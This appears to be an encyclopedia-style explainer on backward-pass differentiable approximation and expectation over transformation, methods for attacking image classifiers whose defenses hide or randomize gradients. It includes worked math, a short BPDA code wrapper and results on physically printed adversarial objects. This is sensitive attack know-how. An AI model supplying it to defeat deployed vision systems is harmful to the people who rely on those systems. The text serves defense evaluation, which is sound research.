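# Backward-pass differentiable approximation and expectation over transformation: attacking defenses that hide or randomize gradients

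## Why can a gradient attack fail against a defense that is not robust?

Backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) and expectation over transformation (EOT) are techniques for attacking machine-learning classifiers, mostly image classifiers, whose defenses hide or randomize the gradients an attacker needs. Researchers use them mainly to test defenses. If a defense fails against one of them, its earlier good results came from weak attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced BPDA and applied it, together with the slightly older EOT, to nine defenses from a single machine-learning conference. Seven of the nine relied on unusable gradients.

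### Classifiers, budgets and the standard attack

An image classifier is a function f that takes an image x, a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and returns a probability for each possible label. A loss function L(x, y) measures how badly that output fits the correct label y. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that f gives to y, so it is near zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. Training adjusts the classifier's weights to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise it.

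An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the classifier mislabels it. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reproduces the best-known one, a photograph that the network GoogLeNet correctly labeled "panda". After someone added a faint layer of computed noise, GoogLeNet labeled it "gibbon" with high confidence.

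The limit is the perturbation budget, ε, and its meaning depends on a norm, which is a way to measure the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so ε = 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to eight of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it permits a large change to a few pixels if the rest barely change. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that such limits match real threats poorly, but defend using them because a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

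To raise the loss efficiently, the attacker needs to know whether to increase or decrease each pixel value. The gradient ∇ₓL gives this information by listing the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel value. Backpropagation computes the gradient using the chain rule of calculus. A network is a chain of simpler functions, say f³(f²(f¹(x))), and the slope of the whole chain is the product of the slopes of those functions. The computer runs the image forward through the layers and stores the intermediate values, then works back from the loss to the image, multiplying in one layer's slope at a time.

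Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats a small step along that gradient. For the ℓ∞ norm the update is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

where α is the step size, the sign function keeps only the direction (+1, −1 or 0) for each pixel, and Π clips the result back into the budget around the original image. The attack usually begins at a random point within the budget. A single step of size ε from the original image is an older and weaker attack, the fast gradient sign method.

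Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave a reason to trust PGD as a test of robustness. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of five images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would find much better solutions, so a model that withstands PGD should withstand all such attacks. But the networks they tested had usable gradients, and a defense can make gradients unusable.

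### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model, its weights and the defense. If the defense draws random numbers at test time, the attacker knows their distribution but not their values. Carlini and colleagues say these numbers may stay secret, like a cryptographic key, because the defender can easily replace them and nobody can extract them by querying the system. The defender may not keep the algorithm secret, in line with Kerckhoffs' principle that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, or has no access to the model at all.

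White-box access helps an attacker little if the attack ignores much of what that access reveals. An adaptive attack is designed after the defense is fully specified, using knowledge of how it works. A "zero-knowledge" attacker, by contrast, computes adversarial examples for the plain classifier, unaware that it is defended. Carlini and colleagues consider surviving this attacker a bare minimum that predicts nothing about later attacks, and the field has largely accepted this. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defenses whose designers tried an adaptive attack rose from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They still broke all thirteen defenses they picked, so the fact that designers tried an adaptive attack is little guarantee that their defense is robust.

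### A zero slope beside a wrong answer

Suppose an "image" is a single brightness value, and a classifier labels it "cat" below 0.65 and "dog" above. A defender adds a function that rounds every input up to the next tenth before classification, h(x) = ceil(10x)/10. The input 0.58 becomes 0.6, which is labeled "cat", and 0.61 becomes 0.7, which is labeled "dog", so there is an adversarial example only 0.03 from 0.58. But h is flat between 0.5 and 0.6, so its slope there is zero. Since the chain rule multiplies slopes, the slope of the whole defended classifier is also zero there. PGD starting at 0.58 therefore computes sign(0) = 0 at every step and never moves.

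A random start could find the answer by luck in this example, because there is only one dimension to search. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs, has 3,072 pixel values, so a random start is unlikely to succeed there.

The staircase comes from *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018), which gives it the general form h(x) = ceil(cx)/c. The paper shows that CLEVER, a score that estimates robustness from gradients at sampled points, would rate a fragile network behind a staircase as highly robust. Ordinary image files already store pixel values in steps of 1/255, so with c = 255 the function leaves every such file unchanged. The defended and undefended networks then give the same answer on every stored image, including adversarial examples, but the defended network's gradient is zero almost everywhere. Smoothing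 the jumps into steep ramps makes the function continuous but hardly helps CLEVER, since a sampled point rarely falls on a ramp.

A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but an attack can also fail when one exists. Robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a specific attack, is therefore an upper bound on the model's true robustness, aside from sampling error. This bound can be very loose when the gradient is useless to the attack.

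### Gradient masking and obfuscated gradients

This condition is called gradient masking: a model lacks gradients useful for an attack, whether or not adversarial examples exist. The term comes from Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, whose *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) also showed why masking protects so little. They tested defensive distillation, which trains a network on another network's probabilities and thereby flattens its gradients around the training images. The fast gradient sign method failed when they computed it directly on the distilled network. They then trained a surrogate, a separate network that imitates the target's answers, and computed the attack on that. The resulting images fooled the distilled network at every setting of the defense they tried. Distillation had not removed these adversarial examples, and the surrogate's gradients were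 enough to find them.

Gradient masking can arise unintentionally. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes classifiers for marked voting ballots that became so confident in training that they often output exactly 1 for one label and 0 for the other. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the network's final scores is the difference between the output probabilities and the correct answer. When floating-point rounding makes the output exactly match the correct answer, that difference is zero, so the gradient that backpropagation computes for the input is also zero. Two of the network types in the study produced zero gradients this way without any defense, and changing the loss function let the attack make progress again.

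Athalye and colleagues use the narrower term "obfuscated gradients" for masking caused by a defense's design, rather than masking that a network develops during training. They distinguish shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding gradients.

Shattered gradients are nonexistent or incorrect because the defense contains a step that has no derivative or is numerically unstable. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change to the pixel either flips no digit or flips one completely, so the derivative is zero or undefined. BPDA runs the real step on the forward pass and replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing gradients.

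Stochastic gradients change from run to run because the defense makes random choices. One defense rescales each image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels and then pads it with zeros at random positions. A gradient computed from one random draw applies to that draw, but the classifier will use another draw when it classifies the finished image. EOT averages gradients over many draws.

Vanishing and exploding gradients come from very long computations. PixelDefend uses a generative model to rebuild the image before classification (an approach known as purification), which involves evaluating a network repeatedly, with each output feeding the next evaluation. Backpropagation through such a chain multiplies many slopes together, and the result can be so small or so large that it is of little use for deciding which way to change a pixel. For example, a hundred factors of 0.9 multiply to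 about 0.00003, and a hundred factors of 1.1 multiply to nearly 14,000.

### Five warning signs

When PGD fails against a defense, the defender needs a way to tell gradient masking from robustness. Athalye and colleagues list five symptoms of masking, all based on the idea that a stronger attacker can do everything a weaker one can. If the stronger attack achieves less, something is wrong with the attack.

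- One-step attacks beat iterative attacks. An iterative attack could take the same single step and stop, so it has no excuse for doing worse. If it does, it has probably become stuck at a local peak of the loss.
- Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks. Someone with full access can always ignore it and run the black-box attack. In the 2016 experiments of Papernot and colleagues, one network had trained on one-step adversarial examples with a small budget (ε = 0.15). At ε = 0.3 a direct attack on it succeeded 10% of the time, and images computed on a surrogate succeeded 39% of the time.
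- Attacks with an unlimited budget do not reach 100% success. Without a limit, the attacker can replace the panda with an actual gibbon. Carlini and colleagues note that an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 is already enough to turn any picture into uniform gray, on which no classifier can do better than guess.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that gradients miss. Athalye and colleagues suggest drawing 100,000 or more random points within the budget. Blind sampling uses no information about the slope, so if it wins, the slope was useless or misleading.
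- A larger budget does not raise the success rate. Every change permitted under the small budget remains permitted under the large one. One of the ballot classifiers in *Busting the Paper Ballot* showed this symptom, with attack results that did not move steadily in one direction as ε grew.

Researchers still commonly compare black-box and white-box attacks to argue that a defense does not obfuscate gradients. *Fluently Lying* (2026), a study of an object detector, reports that adversarial images transferred from other models had practically no effect while white-box attacks had a strong one, and treats this as evidence against obfuscated gradients. This is reasonable, but transfer can also fail because the surrogate model is too different from the target, which is why Carlini and colleagues recommend a surrogate as similar to the defended model as possible. The study left black-box attacks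 that query the detector itself for later work.

### Masking that the signs miss

Passing all five checks does not prove that masking is absent. Athalye and colleagues warned of this, and Carlini and colleagues call their own, longer checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, describe a defense whose original evaluation overstated its robustness. The defense shows a network several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and combines predictions from several of its layers. An attack with no limit on the size of its changes, aimed at the label "cat", turned a blank image into something with cat-like features, which is a sign of healthy gradients. However, the loss surface was full of spikes at the much smaller scale on which a real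 attack moves. Zhang and colleagues refitted the network's last layer so that every test image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, but the defense's original evaluation found one only 60% of the time. Their own attack, built from existing techniques including EOT, cut robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11% at ε = 8/255.

A gradient can be smooth, nonzero and free of randomness and still lead an attack in the wrong direction. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) gives a one-dimensional example. A classifier computes a score z₁ for the correct label and z₂ for the wrong one, and the attacker, starting at x = 0 with a budget of 2, tries to make z₂ − z₁ positive. z₁ falls steeply to the right, while z₂ rises gently to the left. The steep slope of z₁ dominates the gradient, so PGD moves right to +2, where z₁ is still larger and the classifier is still correct.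 The adversarial example is at −2. On one defended CIFAR-10 network, PGD left 73% robust accuracy, while an attack that first pursued the two terms separately left 45%. AutoAttack, a widely used bundle of four different attacks, left 36%, so a varied set of attacks would have caught most of this failure, but running PGD and then looking for obfuscated gradients would not.

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) automates part of the checking by building six tests into the attack procedure. One test detects when the gradient has zero length or its computation returns an error, and the paper prescribes BPDA as the fix. Another samples 100 points from a tiny ball around the input and detects when the loss at those points differs on average by 10% or more from the loss at the center. The fix in that case is EOT. Pintor and colleagues compare the procedure to software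 testing, where passing every test rules out the known bugs but not unknown ones.

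## How does backward-pass differentiable approximation supply a missing gradient?

BPDA needs a substitute on the backward pass for the step that has no useful gradient. The simplest is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. Researchers were already using this substitution to train networks before Athalye and colleagues used it in an attack.

### The straight-through estimator

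*Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (Bengio, Léonard and Courville, 2013) studies networks that save computation by switching off most of their units for any given input. A unit that is off must output exactly 0 so that the computer can skip the associated computation. The switch is therefore a hard threshold, which outputs 1 if its input is positive and 0 otherwise. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, so backpropagation gives no useful gradient for updating the earlier layers. An attacker facing a rounding defense has the same problem.

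One of the solutions Bengio and colleagues tested came from a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. The forward pass applies the real threshold, but the backward pass treats it as the identity function, which has a slope of 1. The gradient at the threshold's output passes straight through to its input, so they named the method the straight-through estimator. The estimate is biased, so its error does not average out over many samples. It has the right sign with a single layer of thresholds, but the sign can be wrong with several layers.

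The straight-through estimator worked well anyway. In a test on handwritten digits, using a network with 2,000 switchable units, about 10% of them on at a time, it misclassified 1.39% of test images, the lowest error of the seven methods compared. An estimator that Bengio and colleagues had proved unbiased misclassified 1.89%, and it needed a learning rate 100 times smaller for the switches than for the rest of the network. *MuProp* (2015) describes the straight-through estimator as biased but low in variance, meaning that its estimates are somewhat off but vary little. The same paper presents an unbiased method that did significantly better on certain tasks, so the bias does sometimes hurt performance.

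The bias in the approximate gradient matters less to an attacker than to someone training a network, because the attacker can run the finished image through the real defense and check whether the classifier mislabels it. If it does, the attack has worked even if the gradients were inaccurate.

### From the identity to any substitute

Many defenses place a preprocessor g in front of an ordinary classifier. Let F(z) be the loss of the plain classifier on an image z, so that the attacker wants to raise F(g(x)). The chain rule gives

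∇ₓF(g(x)) = J(x)ᵀ · ∇F(z), with z = g(x)

where J, the Jacobian of g, is a table holding the slope of every output pixel of g with respect to every input pixel. If g rounds its input, every entry is zero and so is the product.

But the classifier still has to recognize what comes out of g, so most preprocessors change the image only a little: g(x) ≈ x. Athalye and colleagues therefore replace J with the Jacobian of the identity function, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying by that table changes nothing, which leaves

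∇ₓF(g(x)) ≈ ∇F(z), with z = g(x).

The attacker runs the image through the real defense, computes the plain classifier's gradient at the processed image, and uses it to change the unprocessed image.

The same idea works for a layer anywhere in a network and for substitutes other than the identity. If layer h has no useful gradient, the attack goes as follows.

1. Choose a differentiable substitute s whose output is close to that of h on the inputs that h receives.
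2. Run the current image forward through the whole network, using the real h. Store the input u that reaches h.
3. Backpropagate from the loss as usual until the computation reaches h. There, multiply by the slopes of s at u, then carry on as usual down to the image.
4. Take a PGD step along the resulting gradient and clip the image back into the budget.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the real defended classifier gives a wrong label, or until the steps run out.

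The attacker can choose how much of the defense to count as h. JPEG compression, a common defense, separates brightness from color, averages the color values over 2×2 squares, converts each 8×8 block into 64 frequency coefficients, divides each coefficient by an entry in a table, and rounds the result. Decoding reverses these operations as far as possible. Only the rounding lacks a useful slope, so an attacker can replace that step alone and differentiate the rest exactly. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) takes this approach to make perturbations that survive compression. It adds them to personal photographs to stop others from training a deepfake generator on the photographs.

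For a grayscale image, replacing only the rounding step with the identity gains almost nothing over replacing all of JPEG. The decoder multiplies by the same table the encoder divided by and inverts the same frequency transform, so the other slopes cancel and JPEG as a whole has the slope of the identity, apart from clipping at black and white. For a color image, the gradient also includes the averaging step, so it correctly accounts for the loss of fine color detail. The gain is larger when the differentiable steps move or reshape the image. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) attacked a chain of random image transformations, most of them differentiable, and found that using exact slopes wherever they existed made the attack much stronger than using the identity throughout.

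### A rounding defense, step by step

Suppose again that an image is a single number. The defense g rounds it to the nearest 0.25, the loss is g(x)², and the classifier is wrong whenever g(x) exceeds 0.6. The attacker starts at x = 0.58 and moves in steps of 0.03. The budget is ε = 0.10, so x must stay between 0.48 and 0.68.

The true slope of the loss is 2g(x) times the slope of g. The slope of g is zero, so the product is zero and PGD stays at 0.58. BPDA with the identity as substitute replaces the slope of g with 1, which gives 2g(x).

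| Steps taken | x | g(x) | Loss | True slope | BPDA slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.5625 | 0 | 1.5 |

The first step doesn't change the rounded value, since 0.61 still rounds to 0.50. The second step crosses the rounding boundary at 0.625, so the rounded value jumps to 0.75, the loss rises from 0.25 to 0.5625, and the classifier gets the input wrong.

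Each tread of this staircase is flat, so a slope of 1 is wrong at every point, but it is right over longer distances because any move of 0.25 raises g by exactly 0.25. The identity therefore approximates the staircase well for moves that are large compared with its steps, which matter more than infinitesimal moves to an attacker with a budget of 0.10.

The example also shows why the forward pass has to keep the real component. If the attacker uses the identity in both passes, the attack computes x² instead of g(x)². The slope at 0.58 is 1.16, so the first step again leads to 0.61. The attack now uses 0.61 as the defense's output and, because this exceeds 0.6, stops with an apparent success. But the real defense still outputs 0.50, and the classifier is still right. This is the "zero-knowledge" attack on the undefended classifier, because the calculation no longer includes the defense.

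Here the attacker could fix the problem by taking one more step. With real images, a second error arises because the attack computes the classifier's gradient at x, while the classifier receives g(x). The gradients at those two images can point in quite different directions. Athalye and colleagues tried using the substitute in both passes on two of the defenses they broke. This approach failed completely against PixelDefend and was many times less effective than BPDA against thermometer encoding.

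### Choosing a substitute

The identity function takes no work to build, but it works only when the defense's output is similar to its input and the same size. Thermometer encoding does not meet these conditions, because it turns each pixel value into a row of digits. In such cases, an attacker can write a relaxation by hand, which is a smoother version of the same function. Athalye and colleagues replaced each hard comparison in the encoding with a ramp.

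Shin and Song (2017), in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*, wrote a relaxation of JPEG. They kept the other operations as they were and replaced rounding with

r(x) = ⌊x⌉ + (x − ⌊x⌉)³

where ⌊x⌉ is the nearest whole number. For example, 2.32 becomes 2.033 rather than 2. The slope of r is 3(x − ⌊x⌉)², which is zero at a whole number and rises to 0.75 halfway between two of them. So the gradient favors the frequency coefficients that are closest to tipping over into the next value, where a small change to the image will have an effect. The identity makes no such distinction. The drawback is that a coefficient sitting exactly on a whole number gets no gradient at all. In the rounding example, the cubic gives the same path as the identity from 0.58, but an attacker who started at 0.50 would be stuck.

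Shin and Song used their approximation in both passes while crafting an image, then tested the finished image on real JPEG. This works better than using the identity in both passes because r never differs from true rounding by more than an eighth of a step. At x = 0.61 in the example, their approximation would give an output of 0.52, so the attack would not stop too early.

Shin and Song attacked a standard classifier on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled images. With strong compression (quality 25 on a scale of 100) and no attack, the classifier's accuracy was 60.2%. Ten-step attacks at ε = 1/255 that did not account for the compression lowered accuracy to 52.0%, and attacks through the differentiable JPEG lowered it to 12.9%. However, the images made through the differentiable JPEG were so specialized to quality 25 that accuracy on them was 51.8% at quality 75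 and 62.2% without compression. Shin and Song then combined gradients from several quality levels, giving more weight to those at which the attack was doing worst. Accuracy on the resulting images was higher at quality 25, at 27.9%, but fell to 18.0% at quality 75 and 9.1% without compression.

A substitute that imitates the real component more closely does not always give a stronger attack. In *Differentiable JPEG*, Reich, Debnath and colleagues (2024) reviewed the existing approximations and built one whose output is closer to real JPEG than any of them. In a thesis on the same work, Reich compared attacks made with each approximation, testing every attacked image on real JPEG. The table below gives results for ten-step attacks at ε = 3/255, averaged over quality levels from 1 to 99. Accuracy without an attack was 66.8%. Similarity to real JPEG is measured by peak signal-to-noise ratio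 in decibels, where higher is closer.

| Differentiable JPEG | Similarity to real JPEG | Accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|
| Older version, rounding as a sum of sine waves | 38.1 | 43.4% |
| Older version, straight-through rounding | 40.0 | 25.3% |
| Shin and Song, cubic rounding | 38.7 | 15.1% |
| Reich, without straight-through | 42.6 | 14.4% |
| Reich, with straight-through | 43.5 | 15.0% |

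The sine-wave and cubic versions are about equally similar to real JPEG, yet the sine-wave attack left nearly three times as much accuracy. Reich attributes this to the shape of the sine-wave curve. With ten waves, its slope changes sign 20 times between one whole number and the next, so following it often moves a coefficient the wrong way. In Reich's own version, straight-through rounding gave the closest match to real JPEG but a slightly weaker attack. The older straight-through version did much worse than Reich's, so details other than rounding also matter. Reich added, for example, a differentiable way to clip the output to valid pixel values.

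When a component is too complicated to relax by hand, the attacker can train a network to imitate it. The usual procedure, as Sitawarin and colleagues describe it, is to run many images through the real transformation and adjust the network to reduce the distance between its output and the real one. This requires only pairs of inputs and outputs, so it works even for a program whose code the attacker cannot read. But the attack uses the network's gradients, and Reich's comparison shows that a close match in outputs does not guarantee a close match in gradients. Against one random defense, Sitawarin and colleagues found that trained substitutes did worse than the identity function.

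### How much code it takes

The *advertorch* toolbox, described by Ding, Wang and Jin (2019), in *advertorch v0.1*, has a ready-made wrapper for BPDA. It is built on PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks. If `defense` is the preprocessor and `model` is the classifier, two lines produce a system that any gradient attack in the toolbox can use:

```
defense_withbpda = BPDAWrapper(defense, forwardsub=lambda x: x)
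defended_model = nn.Sequential(defense_withbpda, model)
```

The expression `lambda x: x` is the identity function. To use a different substitute, the attacker replaces this expression with another function. The attacker can also supply the backward computation directly through the `backward` argument. If the attacker supplies neither, the wrapper uses the identity.

Advertorch's *bpda.py* follows the algorithm above closely. On the forward pass, the wrapper stores the input and passes the real defense's output, not the substitute's, to the classifier. On the backward pass, it runs the substitute on the stored input, uses PyTorch to compute the substitute's slopes there, and multiplies them by the gradient from the classifier.

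Other libraries need no special wrapper. JAX's documentation page *Higher-order derivatives* builds straight-through rounding from a function called `stop_gradient`, which leaves a value unchanged but makes the library treat it as a constant when computing slopes. The code subtracts `stop_gradient(x)` from x, which gives zero with a slope of 1, and then adds `stop_gradient` of the rounded value. For an input of 3.2, the result is 3.0, as with ordinary rounding, but the slope is 1.0 instead of 0.0.

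### Why BPDA needs more steps

Each BPDA step follows a slightly wrong gradient, so Athalye and colleagues often needed more steps than an attack with correct gradients would take. The extra steps can help when the errors vary from step to step, because such errors tend to cancel over a long run, but they will not help if the error always points the same way.

Flat regions are another reason to run the attack for many steps. In the rounding example, the first step did not change the loss, so an attacker who kept only the steps that raised the loss would have rejected it and remained at 0.58. With a step size of 0.01, the loss would not change until the fifth step crossed the boundary. A short run can therefore end before the attack shows any progress, and someone testing their own defense could mistake this for robustness.

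The advertorch tutorial *Attack, Defense, and BPDA* illustrates the difference. It attacks a small classifier of handwritten digits at ε = 0.15, using 40 steps of 0.01 when there is no defense. It then adds JPEG compression, a reduction in the number of brightness levels, and a filter that replaces each pixel with the median of its neighborhood. The BPDA attack replaces all three with the identity on the backward pass and uses 1,000 steps of 0.005. These settings were chosen for a demonstration, and the tutorial does not test whether fewer steps would be enough.

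### Components that already have a gradient

BPDA can also help when a component is differentiable. Athalye and colleagues note that an attacker can use it on any network to obtain a more useful gradient. If the defender in the rounding example smoothed each jump into a steep ramp, the slope at 0.58 would still be almost zero, while the identity would give the overall trend. The same reasoning applies to PixelDefend's vanishing or exploding gradients.

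Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, used BPDA against defenses that compress and rebuild an image with a neural network. Most of these compressors are differentiable, so exact gradients were available. The researchers still trained a U-Net, a network that turns one image into another, to imitate each compressor, reasoning that the imitation should provide better gradients if the compressor mainly masked them. Attacks using exact gradients and attacks using the U-Net were the two strongest they tried.

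Using a substitute in the backward pass can also weaken an attack. When Sitawarin and colleagues restricted their random defense to differentiable transformations, attacks with exact gradients did far better than BPDA with either the identity function or a trained substitute. An attacker who has a working gradient should therefore try it first and use BPDA as an additional attack.

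## How does expectation over transformation handle a random defense?

Against a random defense, EOT searches for an image that raises the average loss over all the choices the defense could make. Its inventors originally developed it to make physical objects that fool a classifier from many viewpoints.

### Images and objects that fool a classifier from many angles

In July 2017, *Robust adversarial inputs* (Athalye, 2017) responded to other researchers' recent claim that self-driving cars would be hard to fool because their cameras see each object at many scales and angles. Athalye agreed that ordinary adversarial images are fragile. A classifier labeled one altered photograph of a tabby cat "desktop computer", but enlarging the photograph by a factor of 1.002 restored the label "tabby cat". Athalye then optimized the image against a large collection of classifiers, each of which rescaled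 it at random before labeling it. The result fooled the classifier at every scale in the chosen range.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, a paper first posted in 2017, named the method and extended it to solid objects. Let x be the original image, x′ the attacker's version, and t a transformation, such as a rotation, that the attacker draws at random from a chosen distribution T. The attacker wants the classifier to give the transformed image a particular wrong label, y*. The problem is to

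maximize E[ log P(y* | t(x′)) ] while keeping E[ d(t(x′), t(x)) ] below ε

where E is the average over transformations drawn from T, P is the probability that the classifier gives to y*, and d is a measure of distance. The limit applies to the expected perceived distance, which is how different the two images look on average after the transformation. This matters for a solid object because x is then its texture, the flat pattern of colors that covers its surface, and t(x) is a picture of the object from one angle. A viewer sees the picture, so the difference between pictures matters more than the difference between textures.

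In practice, the paper replaced the limit with a penalty. The attack maximized the average of log P(y* | t(x′)) minus λ times the perceived distance, where λ sets the weight of the penalty. It measured distance in LAB, a color space in which equal distances look roughly equal to people.

To improve a texture, the attack also needs the derivative of each picture with respect to the texture. For a fixed pose and lighting, each pixel is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant, so the picture equals Mx + b, where x is the texture, M is a matrix of weights, and b is the background. The researchers modified a renderer to output M and b for each pose, then differentiated this formula.

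They attacked InceptionV3, a standard ImageNet classifier, and chose the target labels at random. The results below come from newly sampled transformations or, for the printed objects, from photographs.

| What they attacked | Views of each | Target label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 flat images | 1,000 random transformations | 96.4% | 0.9% |
| 200 simulated objects | 100 random poses | 83.4% | 1.1% |
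| Printed turtle (target "rifle") | 100 photographs | 82% | 2% |
| Printed baseball (target "espresso") | 100 photographs | 59% | 10% |

The transformations of the flat images included rotation by up to 22.5 degrees, rescaling by factors from 0.9 to 1.4, shifts, noise and changes in brightness. The classifier still labeled the original images correctly 70.0% of the time under the same transformations, so the transformations alone do not explain the errors. The 200 simulated objects came from ten models with 20 target labels each. The attack's average success on them was high, but it could fail badly on individual objects. For the printed objects, the researchers added camera noise, stronger lighting changes and errors in the printer's colors to the distribution. The classifier labeled prints without the attack correctly every time.

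The last two rows cover only two printed objects, which photographers walked around, so they show that such objects can exist but not how often the method would succeed. When the classifier did not choose the target label, it often chose a label related to the target, such as "revolver" or "holster" for the turtle.

Expectation over transformation gives no guarantee for transformations outside the chosen distribution, and a wider distribution generally requires a larger perturbation. Some distributions are too wide for any attack to work. For example, if a transformation replaces every pixel with a random value, no change to the image can affect the result.

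### From camera angles to random defenses

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues pointed out that the same method defeats defenses that transform their input at random. An image that is misclassified under most rotations will usually still be misclassified when the defender rotates it at random.

A random defense is in one respect an easier target than the physical world. The researchers had to approximate the effects of lighting, cameras and printers, but a white-box attacker has the defender's code and can draw transformations from the defense's exact distribution. The random choices can also be inside the network, for example if the defense switches off units at random. Then t stands for one complete set of random choices rather than a change to the image.

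Athalye and colleagues used EOT in this way in their study of nine conference defenses, with two changes to the problem. They returned to the ordinary perturbation budget, which limits the difference between x′ and x before any transformation, because the defenders had stated their claims in those terms. And where the attacker only needs some wrong label, the attack raises the loss for the correct label y instead of the probability of a chosen one. The problem becomes

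maximize E[ L(f(t(x′)), y) ] while keeping ‖x′ − x‖ at or below ε

where f is the classifier and L the loss.

### The gradient of an average

PGD needs the gradient of this average loss. Suppose first that the defense chooses among k transformations with probabilities p₁ to pₖ. The average loss is the sum of pᵢ · L(f(tᵢ(x)), y), and the slope of a sum is the sum of the slopes. The gradient is therefore the sum of pᵢ · ∇L(f(tᵢ(x)), y), which is the average of the individual gradients. In general,

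∇ₓE[ L(f(t(x)), y) ] = E[ ∇ₓL(f(t(x)), y) ].

A defense usually has far too many possible choices to add them all up. The attacker therefore draws n transformations at random, computes the gradient for each, and uses their mean:

g = (1/n) · Σ ∇ₓL(f(tᵢ(x)), y).

This estimate is unbiased, so it is correct on average for any n, and it approaches the true gradient as n grows.

When the random choices come from a continuous range, such as all angles between −10 and 10 degrees, the average is an integral, and exchanging it with the derivative requires some conditions. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019), a survey, gives conditions that usually hold in machine learning. For EOT, the loss must be differentiable for each choice, and a single function with a finite average must bound the size of all the gradients. The probabilities must also vary smoothly with the image,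 which is automatic if the defense draws its random numbers independently of the image.

If a defense includes a rounding step, the average of the gradients over its runs no longer equals the gradient of its average output. Suppose a defense adds uniform random noise between −0.125 and 0.125 to a pixel value and then rounds it to the nearest 0.25. An input of 0.55 becomes 0.50 in 80% of runs and 0.75 in the other 20%, so the average output is 0.55. The average output equals the input at every other value too, so its slope is 1. But the output of each run is flat almost everywhere, so its slope is 0, and averaging more runs still gives 0. BPDA with the identity as the substitute gives each run a slope of 1, which in this case equals the slope of the average output.

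### Two slopes with opposite signs

Suppose a defense picks one of two equally likely transformations. The loss has a slope of +3 with respect to some pixel under one transformation and −1 under the other. The true mean slope is +1, so the attacker should increase the pixel value.

An attacker who draws one transformation sees +3 or −1 with equal probability and moves in the right direction half the time. With ten draws, let k be the number that give +3. The total is 3k − (10 − k) = 4k − 10, which is positive if k is at least 3. Of the 1,024 equally likely sequences of ten draws, 1 has no +3, 10 have one and 45 have two. The other 968 have a positive total, so the attacker moves in the right direction with probability 968/1024, or about 0.945.

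The variance of the mean of n independent draws is the variance of one draw divided by n. Each slope here is 2 away from the mean, so one draw has a variance of 4, and the mean of n draws has a standard deviation of 2/√n. Halving the typical error therefore takes four times as many draws.

| Draws | Standard deviation of the mean | Probability of the right sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.500 |
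| 5 | 0.89 | 0.813 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.945 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.979 |

PGD with an ℓ∞ budget keeps only the sign of the slope, so the errors from using one draw per step may not cancel over many steps. In this example, slopes of +3 and −1 are equally likely, and they produce moves of the same length in opposite directions. Ten steps with one draw each therefore lead nowhere on average. One step that averages ten draws uses the same number of gradients and moves the pixel about 0.89 of a step in the right direction on average. If each step were proportional to the slope, one draw per step would work here, because the +3 moves would outweigh the −1 moves.

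Restarting the attack from new random points does not correct this. Tramèr and colleagues examined a defense that drops random pixels and fills them in again. Its designers had tested it with many restarts but without averaging at each step. Tramèr and colleagues wrote that restarts are typically insufficient when the gradients do not account for the randomness.

Averaging also doesn't remove errors that all draws share. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) analyzes attackers who apply their own random transformations to images so that their attacks transfer better to other models. In its formula, averaging m gradients divides the variance that the transformations add by m, but doesn't reduce their average distortion of the gradient's direction. Similarly, if a BPDA substitute gives a wrong slope on every draw, averaging many draws makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the slope.

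### How many draws are enough?

The number of random draws needed per step depends on how much the gradients vary between draws. Athalye and colleagues found ten draws per step sufficient for a defense that switches off units at random. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that increasing the number of draws from one to five substantially strengthened an attack designed to transfer between defenses, while ten draws gave only slightly better results and took much longer.

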